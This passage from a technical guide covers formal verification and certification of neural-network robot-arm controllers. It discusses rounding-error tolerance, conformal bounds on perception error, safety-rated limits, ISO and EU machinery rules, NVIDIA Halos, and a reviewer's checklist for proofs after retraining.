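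The two-box proof that a joint stays between 2.0 and 2.90 radians fails for a different reason. Its computed bounds reach exactly 2.0 and 2.90, so they leave no room for error. If rounding changes the commanded velocity by 0.001 radians per second, the upper bound becomes 2.9001 and the proof fails, although the joint is in no danger.

Teuber and colleagues restore the guarantee in four steps:

1. They add an error ε of at most δ to the command, or to the sensor reading.
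2. They check that the safe set still works. In every state there must be a command that keeps the robot safe whatever the error is. They treat this as a game in which one player picks the command and an opponent picks the error.
3. They verify the network against the stricter rule, with ε as an extra input. Ordinary network verifiers can do this.
4. A tool called Daisy generates code for the network and chooses the number of digits for each operation so that the total rounding error stays within δ.

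For the joint, the stricter rule is

2.0 ≤ q + 0.1(v + ε) ≤ 2.90

Splitting the range at 2.25, 2.5 and 2.7 gives four boxes. Checking each box proves that the next angle, before ε is added, lies between 2.05 and 2.86 radians. The smaller gap between these bounds and the joint limits is 0.04 radians, so the joint stays within its limits with any command error of up to 0.4 radians per second.

Teuber and colleagues found that a safe set for car cruise control from the earlier VerSAILLE work did not tolerate errors in the command, so they had to change it before they could verify the network. They also tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but they have not yet applied it to an arm.

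Rounding matters most on small computers that use *fixed-point numbers*, which have a set number of binary digits after the point. With ten such digits, dropping the rest causes an error of up to 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. A unit in the second layer of the small reaching policy adds 64 products, so its sum can be off by about 0.06, and the weights in the next layer can enlarge that error.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* (Harikishan, 2024) presents a similar method for reachable sets, implemented in a tool called Nexus. Nexus first computes the reachable sets with an allowance for error in the network's output. If they are safe, it generates fixed-point code whose error provably stays within the allowance, so the safety result also holds for the code. Of 12 benchmarks, including a double pendulum, Nexus proved seven safe with an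 allowance of 0.001 and eight with 0.00001, so whether a proof succeeds can depend on the available precision. The guarantee applies only to the time period that the reachable sets cover.

### When another network locates the objects

A collision proof needs the positions of obstacles, which often come from a camera and a second neural network. The proof then shows only that the arm won't hit an object if the network detects it and places it within, say, 20 mm of its true position. An engineer can add 20 mm to the margin to allow for that error, but no margin helps if the network misses a glass or reports the wrong object, as sometimes happened in the AEGIS tests.

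The 20 mm usually has to come from statistics. Conformal prediction is a common choice because it works with any network:

1. Set up n scenes like those in the real task and measure the true positions of the objects.
2. Run the network on each scene and record its error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a guarantee of 1 − α, use the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin.

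With 99 scenes and a target of 95%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that is 18 mm, the error in a new scene will be at most 18 mm with probability at least 95%. A target of 99.9% requires at least 999 scenes. The engineer should count a missed object as an infinite error. If the network misses an object in five or more of the 99 scenes, the margin becomes infinite, because no finite distance is enough for the 95% target.

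The 95% guarantee is an average over scenes, so it can hold even if the network always gets one type of object wrong. If 4% of the objects are glasses, for example, the network could misplace every one. An engineer can calibrate separately for glasses, but only after realising that they are a problem. The guarantee also requires new scenes to resemble the calibration scenes. It no longer applies if someone changes the lighting or brings in an unfamiliar object, or if the policy starts moving the arm to places where it blocks the camera's view.

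The 5% error rate also applies to each image, so at ten images a second it allows an average of 1,800 bad position estimates an hour, possibly all within the same few minutes. A failure rate per hour, such as the one Thumm, Frei and colleagues gave for their camera-based filter, is more useful for judging the risk to a person.

Engineers can apply the same statistics to the arm's own motion. Lützow and colleagues compared ConfID with a standard form of conformal prediction and another simple method on two simulated systems and an industrial robot. ConfID's sets covered unseen motions more reliably and were similar in size or smaller.

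Liu, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation*, update a conformal bound while a Franka Research 3 is moving. Their barrier filter uses this bound on how much the disturbance on the arm can vary. A fixed worst-case value would give an absolute guarantee but restrict the arm's motion too much, so they estimate the value from a sliding window of recent measurements, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. The arm tracked its path to within millimetres at 1,000 updates a second. The window can follow gradual changes, such as a joint warming up, but if the disturbance changes suddenly, as when a part slips out of the gripper, the bound adjusts only after the change has affected the arm.

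## Safety-rated limits, standards and law

A proof about a learned policy can fail because a measurement, a model or a program was wrong. An industrial arm's safety-rated functions can still stop the arm in that case, because they run on a separate safety controller that doesn't depend on the motion software. Engineers used these functions long before learned policies existed.

### How a safety-rated limit works

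Typical functions limit each joint's angle and speed, the region the arm may occupy, and the speed of the hand. The installer enters the limits and locks them, so the policy can't change them. While the arm runs, the safety controller repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Two independent channels read the joint angles, often from separate sensors.
2. Each channel calculates the joint speeds and, using forward kinematics, the positions of the guarded parts of the arm.
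3. Each channel compares its results with the limits and with the other channel's results.
4. If either channel finds a violation, or if the two disagree, the controller stops the arm.

A fault in one sensor therefore stops the arm instead of letting a limit violation go undetected. Two channels don't help if both have the same fault, such as a wrong tool length in the settings.

The arm always travels some distance past the limit before it stops, and an unverified policy could command full acceleration while the controller reacts. Suppose the hand crosses a safety-rated plane at 0.5 m/s, the controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the hand then brakes at 5 m/s². The hand stops 0.075 m past the plane if its speed stays constant during the reaction time, but 0.325 m past the plane if the policy accelerates it at 10 m/s² during that time. The installer needs the manufacturer's worst-case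 reaction and stopping times for the actual load, and has to assume the worst command the policy could give.

With that distance included, the limit holds for any policy. The safety controller uses only measured angles and speeds, so nobody has to verify the network or even have its weights.

Not every limit on a robot is safety-rated. The FR3's control interface aborts motions that break its published limits, but a reviewer can't assume that this check is as reliable as a safety-rated function. The same applies to a clamp in the policy's own software.

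### How reliable the function has to be

ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades the reliability of safety functions in *performance levels* (PL) from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect people, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
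|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

At 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, one arm running continuously would lose the function about once in 114 years. Among 1,000 such arms, it would happen about every six weeks.

According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, the 2025 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218-1 divides robots into two classes. Class 1 covers very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and usually requires PL b. Class 2 covers all other industrial robots, which must meet the usual higher requirements. In the 2011 edition, the default was PL d with Category 3, a structure in which no single fault may disable the safety function.

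Testing alone can hardly demonstrate such low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails at most once in a million hours, an engineer would need about three million hours of failure-free operation, or 342 years on one arm. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from component data and the design. The level also depends on how many faults the system detects and how well the design guards against faults that affect both channels.

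The camera-based filter by Thumm, Frei and colleagues had a bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. This is just inside the range for PL d, but a PL d rating also depends on other requirements.

### What these limits don't cover

Safety-rated limits on joints, space and speed do not account for objects, so the arm can still knock over a glass or stab a doll inside the permitted space, as in RoboHarm. Detecting a person requires another safety-rated device, such as a laser scanner.

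A stop also interrupts the work, and someone may have to restart the arm, so a verified filter is useful even when safety-rated limits are in place. If a joint's mechanical stop is at 2.90 radians, an engineer might prove that the filter keeps the joint below 2.55 and set the safety-rated limit at 2.60. The safety controller then has to stop the joint only if the filter fails, and it can do so before the joint reaches the mechanical stop if 0.30 radians is enough room.

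### The robot standards

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 (*Robotics*, 2025) covers the robot alone, which it treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished installation, from design and commissioning to maintenance and disposal. A Part 1 certificate for the arm therefore doesn't cover a policy, gripper or workpiece added later.

According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition covered the robot with its tool, but covered the parts, the intended use and the safeguards only by implication. The 2025 edition covers them explicitly.

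Both parts exclude medical uses, so neither would apply to the surgical instrument that Pore and colleagues studied. Part 1 also excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it does not cover a kitchen arm in a home.

ISO/TS 15066 was a separate specification for robots that work alongside people. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* lists its consolidation into ISO 10218 among the main changes of 2025, and IBF Solutions and Machine Design also report the consolidation. However, ISO's sales page for Part 2 (ISO, 2025) describes that part as complementing ISO/TS 15066. The page also mentions refined definitions of "anti-bribery functions" in the robot standard, so some of the page's text seems to come from another standard. A reviewer should use the contact requirements in the 2025 edition and check any older safety case that cites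 only ISO/TS 15066.

### AI inside or outside the safety function

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers two cases that safety engineers need to distinguish. In the first, AI performs part of the safety function, for example by detecting people. In the second, a function without AI keeps AI-controlled equipment safe. A learned policy inside safety-rated limits belongs to the second case, as does a neural network with a conventional filter around it. TR 5469 also covers the use of AI to design safety functions.

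Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have several parts. BSI, the British standards body, lists the same three uses in the new standard's scope and adds verification to the third. That could include a verifier written with an AI coding tool, such as Vibecheck. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

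### The EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the EU's machinery directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to arms sold for factory work but exempts machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories.

The European Parliament lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess, two of which involve machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machines with such systems built in, if those systems ensure safety functions, and in that case only the built-in system must be assessed.

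A network that detects people and triggers a stop ensures a safety function, but a policy that only moves the arm, with separate safety-rated functions around it, apparently doesn't, because its purpose isn't to protect anyone. A conventional filter has no self-evolving behaviour, but it could count as a logic unit that ensures safety functions. The manufacturer of a logic unit can declare conformity without an outside body only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

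It's less clear whether a network with fixed weights is "self-evolving", because the Regulation doesn't define the term. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that a trained network evolved during training, whether or not it continues to learn. On that reading, most learned safety components would need outside assessment. A narrower reading would include only systems that keep learning after deployment. Intertek's view isn't official. The European Commission was still drafting its guide to the Regulation in April 2026, and the guide won't be binding, according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Until this is settled, the developer of a learned safety component should plan for outside assessment.

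Other rules apply to self-evolving machines with some autonomy, even if their AI performs no safety function. The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". A workspace proof or a safety-rated space limit is direct evidence that the arm stays within its movement space, but not that it keeps to its task. A sorting arm could throw a part at someone without leaving that space.

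For these machines, the European Union also requires software-based safety systems to record data about their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. A filter that checks the motion 1,000 times a second makes about 31.5 billion decisions in a year of continuous operation. At 100 bytes each, a complete record would take up about 3 terabytes. The Regulation doesn't specify how detailed the record must be.

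Harmonised standards normally give manufacturers a straightforward way to comply, but they only partly cover the new AI requirements. The European Commission reported that a review of around 670 existing standards was nearly complete, and that it would add restrictions where a standard didn't cover a new requirement. Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but the products must still meet any new AI requirements that apply. Manufacturers can get a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety.

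### How the 2026 amendment treats machinery

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In June 2026, lawmakers adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products and to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies the final law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives its publication date as 24 July.

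The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Council of the European Union (2026) cites possible overlap between the two laws as a reason. A few of the Act's articles still apply to machinery, including the one that determines which AI systems are high-risk.

Under the new text, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for such systems, manufacturers can rely on standards adopted under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change because workers could be injured or killed if AI that protects them fails. The Machinery Regulation's own rules, including the one on movement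 space, will still apply from January 2027.

The two laws also define a safety component differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, the component's designer must intend it to fulfil a safety function. Under the amended AI Act, a component can also qualify if its failure endangers people, whatever its purpose. A learned policy could therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. Its manufacturer could argue that safety-rated limits prevent a faulty policy from endangering anyone. That argument fails if the arm could spill boiling water on someone while staying within every limit.

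Even then, the policy would be high-risk as part of a product only if the product also needed outside assessment.

### NVIDIA Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026 as a set of hardware, software and inspection services for building safety systems. In its technical article, NVIDIA describes the IGX Thor computer, which has a "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run AI. NVIDIA rates the island as "SIL 3 capable". SIL 3 is a reliability level in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, and corresponds to PL e. "Capable" means the island is suitable for a function at that level, but the finished function still has to reach it.

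One Halos application uses external cameras to protect people around robots:

1. AI software detects and tracks people and vehicles.
2. A monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data.
3. Another program combines the reports from different cameras and discards any that arrive too late.
4. A simple state machine on the safety island changes the robot's speed, sends a stop signal or temporarily switches off some of the robot's own safety functions.

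NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift loading a trailer. Inside the trailer, the forklift's sensors mistake walls and cargo for obstacles and keep stopping it. The system therefore switches off the forklift's onboard protection while the cameras detect no workers in the loading area, and restores it when a worker enters or the images become unreliable. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, inspected this safety concept. But if the AI overlooks a worker in an otherwise normal image, the monitor may not detect the error, in which case the onboard protection stays off, however reliable the state machine is.

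At launch, NVIDIA (2026) offered the software only as early access, and TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the hardware and software for certification readiness. The first adopter, Agility, was using parts of Halos to detect people near its humanoid robot Digit, and final certification was pending.

NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* calls the hardware "certifiable" in one place and "certified" in another. It refers to third-party documents for the exact scope, and a buyer should ask for them. NVIDIA also runs an accredited inspection lab that issues inspection certificates, but an outside agency has to certify the finished system.

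NVIDIA doesn't describe any proof about a learned policy in these documents. Halos supports protective functions that can stop or slow a robot whose policy is unverified.

### Where a proof fits in certification

A certifier has to consider both random hardware failures and design errors. Performance levels mainly describe how often the hardware fails. A design error exists in every copy of the controller from the start, and a formal proof can be strong evidence that a particular error is absent. The Machinery Regulation requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, so a proof about that logic is directly relevant.

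For a filter that keeps a verified stop available, the certification case needs evidence for four claims:

- **The rule is safe.** The proof by induction shows this, under its assumptions.
- **The program follows the rule.** This takes code review, testing or a proof about the code itself.
- **The computer runs the program reliably.** A performance level or SIL rating covers this.
- **The assumptions hold for this arm.** Measurements have to support the bounds on braking, delay and tracking error.

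If the filter runs on an ordinary computer, there isn't enough evidence that the hardware is reliable, however good the proof is. The developer can either move the filter to safety-rated hardware, or use separate safety-rated functions to protect people and the filter to avoid unnecessary stops.

IEC 61508 lists formal proof among its techniques for verifying software. It also requires justified confidence in tools whose errors could hide a defect. Neural network verifiers are such tools, and some have produced wrong results in verification competitions, which gives a certifier reason to question them. A proof that a second, simpler program can check would be easier to accept.

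NVIDIA's launch documents don't mention a learned arm controller or filter certified on the basis of a formal proof. One could still exist, because companies often keep safety documentation private. NVIDIA, for example, requires a confidentiality agreement before it shares its application note on using Halos for safety.

### A reviewer's checklist

| Item | What to ask for | Reason to reject the claim |
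|---|---|---|
| Property | The exact formula, with units, and a list of the links, tools and loads it covers | It covers one decision, but the developer claims that the whole motion is safe |
| Model | The equations of motion, heaviest load, decision rate and delay | The real arm carries more or runs at a different rate |
| Region | The permitted inputs and starting states, and whatever keeps the arm inside them | The region is empty, or the arm can leave it |
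| Tool | The verifier's name, version, settings and full output | The developer counts timeouts or sampled estimates as proofs |
| Assumptions | A measured bound for each assumption and a way to detect when it fails | A bound describes typical conditions instead of the worst case |
| Fallback | The arm's response to a failed sensor, a late check or a state with no safe command | The filter passes on the policy's command unchanged |
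| New proof | A list of changes that invalidate the proof, and a checksum of the verified weights | The weights on the robot have a different checksum |

The reviewer can test some of these answers on the robot by disconnecting the camera, delaying a message and overloading the computer to see whether the fallback works. For the first tests, the arm should move slowly with nobody nearby, because the reviewer hasn't yet confirmed that the fallback is safe.

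### After retraining or another change

Retraining can change a network's output on any input, so no proof about the old network applies to the new one, even if the new one scores better on the task. The table shows what an engineer has to recheck after common changes.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New weights | One-step bounds, reachable sets and violation rates |
| New gripper, tool or heavier load | Link shapes, arm model, braking distance and safety-rated settings |
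| New decision rate or computer | Delay, timing and rounding error |
| Moved table, wall or camera | Workspace formulas, calibration and object-position errors |
| New objects or lighting | Object-position errors and missed detections |
| Bug found in the verifier | Every result from the affected version |

A filter's proof can remain valid after retraining if it assumes nothing about the policy, but the engineer has to check for such assumptions. RAIL's acceleration bound, for example, comes from demonstrations, and statistics on object positions can depend on how the policy moves the arm.

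The legal test for a changed machine is much narrower. The European Union defines a *substantial modification* as one that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Retraining that the manufacturer planned doesn't meet this definition, even though no proof about the old network covers the retrained one. An engineer therefore can't use the legal definition to decide when a new proof is necessary.

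A developer can make re-verification part of releasing each new version. The release system runs all the network checks on the new weights and records the weights' checksum with the results. The robot then loads only weights that have a matching record. This record also helps meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements that a machine identify the software it needs to operate safely and log new versions of its safety software for five years.
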